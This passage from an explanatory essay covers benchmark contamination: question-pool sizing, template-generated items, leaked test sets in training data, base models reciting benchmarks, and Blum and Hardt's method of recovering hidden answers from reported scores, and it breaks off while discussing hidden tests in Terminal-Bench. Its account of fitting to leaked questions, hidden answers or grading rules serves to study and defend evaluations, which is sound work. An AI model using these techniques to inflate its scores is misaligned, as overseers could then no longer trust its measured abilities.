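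ETS at first thanked Kaplan. It suspended the test for the last week of December 1994, then offered it for only two or three weeks a month through most of the following August. It also began rotating several pools and wrote new questions faster. ETS studied how much tests overlapped, how easily people could memorise questions, how many points they gained from knowing questions in advance, and how to detect suspicious patterns of answers.

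ETS also sued Kaplan. The judge dismissed the claims of fraud and breach of contract but left the copyright claim for trial. Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, reported that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again.

Kaplan told reporters that it had done nothing an ordinary student couldn't do. Motz thought this could be misleading, because the company had organised test-takers across the country. He also noted that Kaplan might have wanted to delay computerised testing until its own courses caught up. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised. The episode shows that an organised group could collect the questions, but it doesn't show that many students were already doing so.

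Even so, ETS had reason to expect trouble. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, quotes court documents in *ETS and Test Cheating* showing that ETS staff warned a year before the launch about groups pooling what they remembered. One test designer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule this out. Cole later conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

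A cap on the exposure rate would not have been enough, because it limits the share of tests that include a question, not the number of people who see it. About 105,000 students were expected to take the GRE on a computer in 1994. At that volume, a question with an exposure rate of 20% would reach about 21,000 people in a year, and the tester would eventually have to retire it.

AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers than exams for people, but the providers of closed models receive every question word for word, so they don't have to rely on anyone memorizing the questions.

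### What if everyone can study the whole pool?

Ferreira told The Dartmouth that Kaplan had wanted ETS to use 10,000 questions. John Katzman, who founded Kaplan's rival The Princeton Review, suggested the same number in a 1994 comment that Elon University has archived, but he wanted to use questions that were already public. He reasoned that nobody could memorise enough of them to matter.

The questions for the US amateur radio exams are also public, but the pools are much smaller. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires each pool to have at least ten times as many questions as one exam and to be made public before it is used. NCVEC, which maintains the pools, normally releases each one, with the answers marked, six months before it takes effect, and revises it every four years (*Amateur Question Pools*).

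The pool for Technician, the entry-level amateur radio licence, has 409 questions, down from 412, according to *New Technician Question Pool Takes Effect July 1* (2026) by ARRL, the national association for amateur radio. ARRL's *New General Question Pool Released for Ham Radio Licensing* (2022) gives 432 questions for the General pool on its release, and its *New Amateur Extra Class Question Pool Released* gives 603 for Extra, the highest licence. ARRL's *Withdrawn Questions* lists seven General and two Extra questions that the organisers have since removed because of errors, omissions or rule changes.

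| Licence | Questions per exam | Minimum pool | Pool after listed withdrawals | Pool divided by exam length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 | 350 | 409 | 11.7 |
| General | 35 | 350 | 425 | 12.1 |
| Extra | 50 | 500 | 601 | 12.0 |

If questions are used evenly, two exams drawn from a pool ten times as long as the exam will share 10% of their questions on average. Someone who fails the Technician exam and retakes it will see about three of the same questions. But this overlap matters little when candidates can study all 409 questions in the pool in advance.

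A candidate needs 26 correct answers out of 35 to pass, according to Ran Chen's *FREE FCC Amateur Radio Technician License Exam Guide 2026*. Each question has four options, so somebody who understands nothing will guess right about a quarter of the time. If that person memorises 269 answers, about 66% of the pool, their average score will be 26, and they will pass slightly more often than not. If they memorise about 320, their chance of passing is roughly 95%.

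Whether that is a problem depends on what the exam is for. Wainer recounts the psychologist Bert Green's argument that a question pool is like a dictionary handed out before a spelling test, and that a student who learns every word has earned the score. As with the driving theory test, the argument holds only where the pool covers most of what a candidate has to know. The radio pool can do that for many of the regulations, but a candidate may remember the answer to an electrical problem without being able to solve it with different numbers. A pass shows that the candidate knew or recognised most of the answers, which may be enough for a beginner's licence.

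A pass would show less about a language model, since its training data could include the whole pool and its answers. Revising the pool every four years gives only limited protection. ARRL's *New Technician Class Question Pool Released* (2025) lists 27 new questions and about 155 modified ones in the latest version, which leaves about 227 unchanged. A model that had memorised the old pool and otherwise guessed would average 95% if it recognised all the modified questions. If it had to guess on all of them, it would average 67%, which is below the pass mark.

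### How large should the pool be?

Ten times the length of the test is a reasonable rule for limiting overlap between two tests, but it takes no account of how many tests there will be. To choose a size for a private pool, a tester needs the length of each test, the number of runs expected before the next renewal, and the share *c* of a test that a developer may already have seen. Solving the exposure formula for *N* gives

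*N* = *n*/[1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*r*)]

where *r* is the number of earlier runs. When *c* is small, this is close to *n* × *r*/*c*, so halving the tolerated share roughly doubles the pool.

Suppose four developers will each test six models in a year, on 100 questions per run, and the tester doesn't want memorisation to add more than 3 points to the score of a model that solves 40% of unseen questions. The formula for memorised questions then allows a developer to have seen 5% of the test. These are the pool sizes needed under different rules:

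| Rule | Questions needed for the year |
|---|---|
| Draw at random and never retire, if developers keep questions to themselves | 9,800 |
| Draw at random and never retire, if developers share everything | 44,900 |
| Retire each question after one run | 2,400 |
| Never give the same developer a question twice | 600 |
| Test all four developers on six fixed dates, then retire the questions | 600 |

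The calculation for the first two rules uses the last run of the year, when a developer has made five earlier runs and all four developers together have made 23. Random reuse needs a huge pool because it avoids repeats only by chance. Retiring every question after one run avoids them completely, with about a nineteenth as many questions as random reuse would need if developers shared everything.

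Keeping a record of which developer has seen which question cuts the requirement to 600, but the last developer to receive a question may get it months after the other three. Testing all the models on fixed dates avoids that delay without needing more questions. It also lets the tester give every model the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise, but developers would have to wait up to two months for a result. If the tester reruns old models to link one set of questions to the next, those runs should happen on the same date, because each run shows the new questions to a provider.

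The 600 is a minimum. A tester who fills quotas by subject needs enough questions in each subject, and near-copies should count as one question. Some questions will also turn out to be faulty. The radio examiners have withdrawn seven of 432 General questions, and at that rate a pool of 600 would need about ten spares.

If the tester reuses questions, selecting them unevenly raises the required pool size further. When a fifth of the questions fill half the places in each test, as in the earlier example, the pool needs about 15,300 questions instead of 9,800.

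## Do questions generated from a template count as new questions?

A pool of 600 questions is expensive if people have to write each one, but a program can produce a million in seconds. The tester writes a template, which is a question with blanks, together with rules for filling the blanks and a formula for the answer. Educational testers call this automatic item generation. Here is a template for a school arithmetic question:

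*Name* buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives *c* pencils to each of *d* friends. How many pencils does *Name* have left?

The program picks the name from a list of 100. It picks *a* and *b* from the whole numbers between 11 and 20, and *c* and *d* from those between 2 and 11. With these ranges nobody can give away more pencils than they have, because *a* × *b* is at least 121 and *c* × *d* is at most 121. The answer is *ab* − *cd*. Three of the resulting questions have these details:

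| Name | Boxes (*a*) | Pencils per box (*b*) | Pencils per friend (*c*) | Friends (*d*) | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 12 | 15 | 4 | 6 | 180 − 24 | 156 |
| Ben | 18 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 198 − 35 | 163 |
| Chloe | 14 | 20 | 3 | 9 | 280 − 27 | 253 |

With 100 names and ten choices for each of the four numbers, the template can produce a million questions. Memorising the answer to Amira's question doesn't help a model with Ben's, but a model that has learned to multiply the first two numbers, multiply the last two and subtract will get all million right.

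The effective pool size is the number of items different enough that knowing one does not help with another. The pencil template counts as about a million items for a model that only memorises answers, but as one item for a model that has learned the pattern. A cautious tester should therefore count templates. Learning half of a benchmark's templates raises a model's average score as much as memorising half of an ordinary pool, however many questions the tester generates from each template. LLMEval-Fair expanded 78,009 questions into 228,604, which raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

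### What happened when researchers changed the numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each number, and added conditions, for example that a division must give a whole number. They read ten generated questions from each template, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had solved. They generated 50 questions from each template, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

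Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88% of the originals and an average of 82.1% of the variants, although GPT-4o's scores were nearly the same (95% and 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

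Adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer lowered scores the most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis. On questions like this, Phi-3-mini scored 18%, compared with 85% on the originals, and GPT-4o scored 63.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

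### Were the drops just chance?

The spread between sets is weak evidence for that view. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of the study, pointed out that chance alone would produce a larger spread if the questions were independent. Gemma2-9B solved 79.1% of questions, so its scores on sets of 100 independent questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with the 3.0 observed.

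The missing variation shows how similar the questions from one template are. Every set has one question from each template, so easy and hard templates affect all the sets equally. If ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same template, then

variance between sets = (1 − ρ) × variance expected from independent questions

For Gemma2-9B this gives a ρ of about 0.46. From ρ we can work out how many unrelated questions would measure the model's wider ability as precisely as *T* templates with *m* questions each:

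equivalent number of unrelated questions = *Tm*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

For Gemma2-9B, the 5,000 generated questions gave about as much precision as 213 unrelated ones. Increasing *m* hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed *T*/ρ, which is 218 for this model. Phi-3.5-mini's results on questions from the same template were less alike, so for that model the 5,000 were equivalent to about 420. These figures describe only precision, and a developer who wants to beat the test still has just 100 templates to learn.

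Whether models really did worse on the variants depends on how one treats the original 100 questions. ICLR Blogposts treated the originals and the variants as separate random samples, and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results may come from a mistake in the study's table. The table gives the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B the same score on the variants, though they differ by 17 points on the originals. It also gives the two versions of Llama3-8B the same score on the variants, though they differ by 13 points on the originals.

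In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test and found that most of the drops were significant. They treated the score on the original questions as exact, which overstates the significance of the drops. The standard error of Phi-3.5-mini's average over 50 sets is only about half a point, so its 5.9-point drop looks very large by comparison. But its scores on single sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the originals were just another set, its score of 88% on them would be 1.7 standard deviations above average, which is not very unusual. Gemma2-9B's score on the originals was 2.6 standard deviations above average, which is harder to attribute to chance.

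Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They replied that anyone who truly understands a question should still solve it when the names change, so chance should play almost no part. That standard is reasonable for names, but new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

In this case they probably did. The critique, published in ICLR Blogposts, examined the one template that the paper prints in full. The original question has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template picks between 100 and 500 toys and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original question. The critique estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with these ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. For Llama3-8B the difference was less than one percentage point.

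Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and compared each original question with its 50 variants. Eight models showed a significant change, when about one would be expected by chance. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which they found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

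Educational testers call features that can change without affecting a question's difficulty "incidentals", and features that do affect it "radicals". The numbers were supposed to be incidentals but turned out to be partly radicals. Template writers have to check for this, because a mistake in one number's range affects every question the template produces.

### How newer models handle irrelevant details

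ICLR Blogposts found that the irrelevant clauses had a significant effect on every model, so chance doesn't explain it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, that many such clauses may not be irrelevant. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with these clauses, so the study had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. For example, it rejected a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were reclassified as two-pointers, which could well change the total.

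With all 945 clauses, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. With only the 117 irrelevant clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the model tested was a 2024 version, so its smaller loss must have come from the choice of questions.

I would not conclude from this that the 2024 drops were all due to ambiguity, though.

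 A small kiwi is plainly still a kiwi, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

### Harder templates and partly learned ones

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, applied the same idea to harder problems. They took 115 competition problems from MATH, a public collection, and 115 mathematical puzzles from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, which they rewrote as mathematics questions. For each problem, a short program picks new numbers, computes the answer and writes out the question. The researchers generated five variants of each problem. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

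| Model | MATH originals | MATH variants | All five MATH variants right | LeetCode originals | LeetCode variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 92.5 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 50.1 |

All 33 models on the leaderboard did worse on the variants of both kinds of problem. Memorisation is a natural explanation for the drop on MATH, which has been online for years. But all four models in the table lost more points on LeetCode, which Hong and colleagues chose because models were unlikely to have seen its puzzles written as mathematics. This suggests the variants were harder, even though the researchers controlled difficulty by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. Alternatively, the models may have seen the LeetCode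 numbers and answers in the original programming puzzles.

The column for all five variants again shows that five questions from one template provide more information than one question but less than five independent questions. GPT-4o got all five MATH variants right for 57% of the problems. If its results on the variants were independent, the figure would be only 27% (0.767⁵). If it always got either all five variants of a problem right or all five wrong, the figure would be 77%.

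Models can also learn only part of a template. In a Caesar cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "ab" becomes "bc". Musawi and Lu (2025) proposed the cipher in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* as a test that models can't memorise, because a program can encode endless new texts. In December 2024, GPT-4o decoded all 25 English texts with a shift of 3, the most common shift online, but only 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. It decoded only 28% of texts made of nonsense words, even with a shift of 3.

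Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage at a shift of 3 to contamination. If they are right, new texts alone would not remove the advantage, so their test resists contamination only when the tester varies the shift. GPT-4o had learned something more general than individual answers but less general than the cipher itself, so for this model the effective pool size was between one and the number of texts.

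### How many examples does it take to learn the pattern?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured this with video games in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The researchers built a game called CoinRun, in which the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of the level. A program generates each level from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices.

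"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 game levels, then tested them on levels they had never seen. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even at 16,000. The agent that did best on the new levels had an unlimited supply and saw about two million different levels in training.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. In a separate experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had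 learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The figure of 10,000 doesn't carry over to language models, because the game agents started with no knowledge and larger networks generalised better from the same number of levels. A language model that can already do arithmetic may need no pencil questions at all. But the same generator can still produce two kinds of overfitting. An agent trained on a few hundred levels memorises them and does worse on new ones. If the supply is unlimited, the agent learns how the generator builds levels, and testing it on new levels from that generator no longer shows a gap.

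Learning one set of templates doesn't necessarily help with others. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions from 50 templates, each made harder with an extra clause. Its score rose only slightly on different templates of the same difficulty, and fell on templates with two extra clauses. This was one experiment on one small model, but it is what we would expect if the 10,000 questions taught the model little more than 50 questions would.

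### Can a public generator replace a secret pool?

Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, argues that generated questions can count as new: "Nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed." EnigmaForge generates logic puzzles and hides them in letters, receipts and logbooks. The program invents facts, such as which crate belongs to whom, and then derives clues from them. It proves that only one set of facts fits all the clues, and that removing any clue would allow a second solution. In the main version of the test, the model gets the documents without a question. It has to notice that there is a puzzle, solve it, and take the action that a rule in the documents requires.

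These puzzles are much harder for current models than school arithmetic. Of the 25 models Eisner tested, GPT-6 Astra did best, getting every fact and the action right in 80.3% of cases. GPT-6 Sol did so in 74.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 39.8%.

A tester can generate new puzzles at any time, so memorising the published ones is useless. But the generator is public too, so a laboratory could use it to produce an unlimited supply of puzzles with correct answers. Eisner concedes that a laboratory could train on these and overfit to the generator's style.

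One published EnigmaForge puzzle shows what a model might learn from training on others like it. A clue reads "Nothing in the record states the consignment tag carried Juno's mark", and adds that the absence is itself the record. In ordinary English this leaves open whether the tag carried the mark, but in EnigmaForge it is apparently a stock way to state that it did not. Training on thousands of puzzles would teach a model this convention, which it would otherwise have to guess. Once the clues are clear, the logic is fairly mechanical. A simple baseline program that applies them one after another scores 0.998 out of 1 on recovering the facts.

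A tester could check whether published puzzles have leaked into training data by publishing the puzzles from some seeds, withholding those from others, and comparing how the next generation of models scores on the two sets. Using the same templates for both sets would make the comparison more precise. If ρ is 0.5, the gap that typically arises by chance would be about 30% smaller.

But this comparison can't detect training on the generator, which would raise both scores equally. To detect it, the tester needs puzzles of the same kind from another source, such as a second generator with different wording and different kinds of clue. Developers must not have trained on the second generator, so some secrecy is still necessary.

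A few hundred templates are easier to keep secret than a hundred thousand questions, but templates also become less useful as they are used. Anyone who saw the questions about Amira, Ben and Chloe, including a closed model's provider, could work out the template behind them. The pool sizes in the previous section therefore apply to templates. If developers can recognise each template from a single example, a tester who needs 600 questions for the year would need about 600 templates.

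### When is learning the generator the same as learning the skill?

As with the driving theory questions, training on a generator is harmless if its questions cover the whole skill. For example, if a program can generate a multiplication question for any two numbers of up to ten digits, a model that always answers correctly can multiply numbers of that size, however it learned to do so.

The pencil template tests much less than it seems to, because every question it generates requires the same steps with different numbers. A model can learn those steps and answer correctly without turning the story into a calculation, which is the skill the template is supposed to test. A tester can check for this by changing the story so that each of Amira's six friends gives her four pencils. The answer is now 204, but a model that has learned only the pattern will still output 156. Like the hand-altered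 coding tasks, this check changes what the question requires, which filling in the blanks differently cannot do.

CoinRun has a similar gap because the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to run right and avoid obstacles scores as well as one that has learned to look for the coin. Testing on two million of these levels can't distinguish the two agents, but testing on a few levels with the coin elsewhere could.

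The problem is more serious for EnigmaForge, because it is meant to measure whether a model can discover an unstated task. Every puzzle hides the same kind of task and ends with the same choice between registering something and holding it. A model that had trained on the generator would know what to look for before reading the first document. It would still have to work to solve the clues, but the effective pool size for measuring task discovery could be close to one.

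## What happens when questions leak?

A question pool, whether written by people or generated from templates by a program, protects a benchmark only while developers don't have the questions. A leak is any exposure that lets a question, its answer or its grading rule reach the people who train models. By the formula for memorised questions, leaking a fifth of the pool can add 12 points to the score of a model that solves 40% of unseen questions. Questions can leak through publication, reworded copies in training data and the tests themselves, since even a reported score reveals a little about the answers.

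### Questions on the open web

Many benchmark authors post their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where companies' crawlers can collect them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) adds that authors often build their questions from text that was already public, so some of the material may be in training data before the benchmark exists. People also copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026), so deleting the original does not remove the copies.

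Outsiders can rarely check how much leaked material a model was trained on, but the developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched that data for benchmark questions. The data for the final training stage, reinforcement learning, contained at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic word for word. The developers had also used ZebraLogic to evaluate the model.

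Reworded copies are harder to find because developers usually filter their data by looking for runs of words that match a test question, and a paraphrase has few of those. Spiesberger and colleagues compared embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only 1% of the data from its main training stages, and still found equivalents of 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Some of these matches may not be leaks, since two people can invent the same programming exercise independently.

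A model can be trained on a question without memorising its answer. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning stage. If the model had memorised the answers to half the puzzles, it would have reached about 64%. Spiesberger and colleagues think the 4.5-point rise probably came from training on the puzzles, but reinforcement learning could also have improved the model's general reasoning. The score had already risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, and they found no copies of the puzzles in that stage's data.

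A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that copies raise scores. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test questions. The models scored higher when the text contained more copies.

### A test set labelled "train"

A leak in July 2026 began with a misleading label. A German consortium had just released Soofi S, an open language model, along with much of its training data. One part of that data, QA-base, contained reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks have a training set, which developers may use, and a separate test set. QA-base was supposed to draw only on the training sets.

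GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, has no training set. Hugging Face hosts its test questions in a single set, which it labels "train" by default. The consortium's program selected sets by label, so it took these questions, including the GPQA Diamond subset. People outside the project noticed them in the published data. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the mistake and explained how it had happened in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

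The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the stage that used QA-base. Over the same period, its score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions, so nothing in the training record looked suspicious. To find out how much of the GPQA rise came from the leak, the consortium would have to repeat the training without the GPQA questions.

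An audit found that the same mistake had let three other benchmarks into the training data, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S. Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated every model's averages. They now check each dataset against a list of approved training sets, which addresses the cause. They also search the final data for runs of words that match test questions, but that search alone might well have missed the GPQA questions because they were paraphrases.

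The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the rankings did not change and that Ellamind, a consortium member, confirmed the results on test data it had kept back. Ellamind's staff helped build the model, so this check was not independent. Nicolas Flores-Herr, who worked on the project, said the episode showed the value of openness. He has a point, because a company that keeps its training data secret could make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out.

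### Leaks through testing, and on purpose

Testing also exposes private questions to the companies that run the models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), for example, which tests models' grammar and translation in 30 languages, publishes a leaderboard and a few illustrative examples but keeps its test questions private. It has tested 53 models in 82 configurations, and models from three providers judge the translations.

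Some testers leak their questions deliberately, as the Fudan researchers did with the whole LLMEval-Fair pool. This lets other people check the questions and repeat the tests. It is also the easiest kind of leak to handle, because everyone knows what leaked and when. A model whose training data ended before the release can't have learned the questions from the published files, although its developer may have received some of them in earlier tests.

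### What a score gives away

Scores can reveal the answers even if the answer key never leaves the tester's computer. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this for machine learning competitions, in which entrants submit a list of answers and the organiser reports what share of them is right. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing about them does the following:

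1. Submit 100 lists of random answers. Most will score between 40% and 60%.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%. On average these agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

The final list will get about 71 of the 100 questions right. On new questions, the entrant would still be guessing and would score 50%.

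With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the gain is roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*) while *k* is small compared with *n*. Rounding the scores is a poor defence. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when reported scores are off by up to 1/√*n*, which is 10 percentage points on a test of 100 questions.

Language model developers are unlikely to submit random answers, but a developer who repeatedly tests a model on hidden questions and keeps the changes that raise the score is also fitting the model to those questions.

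Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size η and applies this rule to each submission:

if the new score is more than η above the best reported so far, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η; otherwise, report the previous best again

Suppose η is 2 points and the entrant's best reported score is 70%. The entrant sees 70% again if a new submission scores 71.5% or 50%, and 74% if it scores 74.3%. The entrant therefore can't tell slightly lucky submissions from unlucky ones, and can see at most about 50 improvements between 0% and 100%.

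For the ordinary leaderboard, the error the attack can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large. Under the Ladder, the error grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the limit on the error by only 26%.

This guarantee is too loose to be much use for a typical benchmark. With 500 questions and ten submissions, even the best choice of η guarantees only that the reported best score is within about 37 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The Ladder did far better in an experiment where Blum and Hardt attacked simulated leaderboards scored on 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among the same number of random submissions.

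That experiment used a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission, question by question, with the previous best and divides the standard deviation of the differences by √*n*. If the two submissions differ on 50 questions in a 500-question test, the step is about 1.4 points, so the new one needs a net gain of at least eight questions.

Real entrants may do much less harm than the attack. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a competition on the contest website Kaggle, the ranking hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred. Limiting submissions also helps. On 500 yes-or-no questions, the attack gains about 21 points with 500 submissions but about 3 with 10.

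Both defences are weaker if one entrant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each entrant, so extra accounts bring no advantage.

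Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout for a slightly different situation, in which developers have some data of their own and want to check their results against hidden data. Their method, Thresholdout, applies this rule:

if the scores on the developer's data and the hidden data differ by less than a threshold, report the score on the developer's data; otherwise, report the hidden score plus random noise, and deduct one from a budget

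The threshold also includes random noise. Suppose it comes to 4 points and a model scores 82% on the developer's questions. If the model scores 80% on the hidden questions, Thresholdout reports 82%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the model scores 70%, Thresholdout might report 70.8%, and the budget falls by one. Thresholdout stops answering once the budget runs out. The number of checks it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided only a limited number of those checks reveal overfitting.

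A benchmark with public and hidden parts could use this rule, but the two parts would have to be equally hard. GPT-5 scored 8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks than on its public ones. That gap would have used up some of the budget even if the only reason for it was that the commercial tasks were harder. Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout helps once the questions themselves have leaked.

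### Base models that recite the test

A base model is a language model trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. To test one, people usually show it a few solved examples followed by a new question, and stop it once it has answered. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues let the models keep writing after they had answered. Some of them produced other questions from the same test, along with the answers.

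Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with the benchmark's own solutions, although none of this text was in its input. It also reproduced a typo from the original, "examble".

Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question together with any options or accompanying passage and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, the output had to match the benchmark's own program, so a different program that also worked did not count.

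They tested four base models on 20 benchmarks, then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

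ERNIE fell from first place to last. It also came last under a looser rule that required only the question to match.

Recitation is not always evidence of a leak. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it, which accounts for about a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lost.

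The strict rule can also miss leaks. A model trained on paraphrases, such as Soofi S, might never reproduce the originals. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem statements, yet only 6.1% of the problems counted as leaked.

If the rule catches every leak, the adjusted score is a lower bound on skill, because it gives the model no credit for leaked questions it could have solved by itself. For example, a model that can solve 60% of unseen questions will have an adjusted score of 30% if half the test has leaked. On HumanEval, only six of the 164 problems did not count as leaked. ERNIE solved all six, which gave it the highest possible adjusted score, 3.7%.

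The published figures also make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the leaked questions and the rest separately:

| Benchmark | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Correct among leaked questions | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (6 questions) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% (73 questions) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% (about 260 questions) |
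| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% (293 questions) |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the leaked questions than on the rest, a gap of nearly six standard errors. It scored 50% on the rest, about what the other three models scored on the whole benchmark (48% to 51%). The leak may therefore explain ERNIE's entire lead on GPQA, but the adjusted score of 32.8% probably understates the model's ability by a lot. On HumanEval and OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost equally well on both groups, though so few questions are left that the comparison is weak evidence.

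Dropping leaked questions from the test, instead of marking them wrong, gives a fairer estimate of skill if the remaining questions are equally hard. Both methods can still overestimate skill when leaks go undetected. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval+ was 78.7%, even though it could recite almost every problem.

### Leaked grading rules and remembered fixes

A model can also gain from knowing how a tester will grade its work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an AI agent tasks to carry out by typing commands, then runs tests that the agent can't see. The benchmark is public, so the tests could still end up in training data. In one task, the agent must harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't include limits on how high or low each of the four voices may go, but the hidden tests check this.

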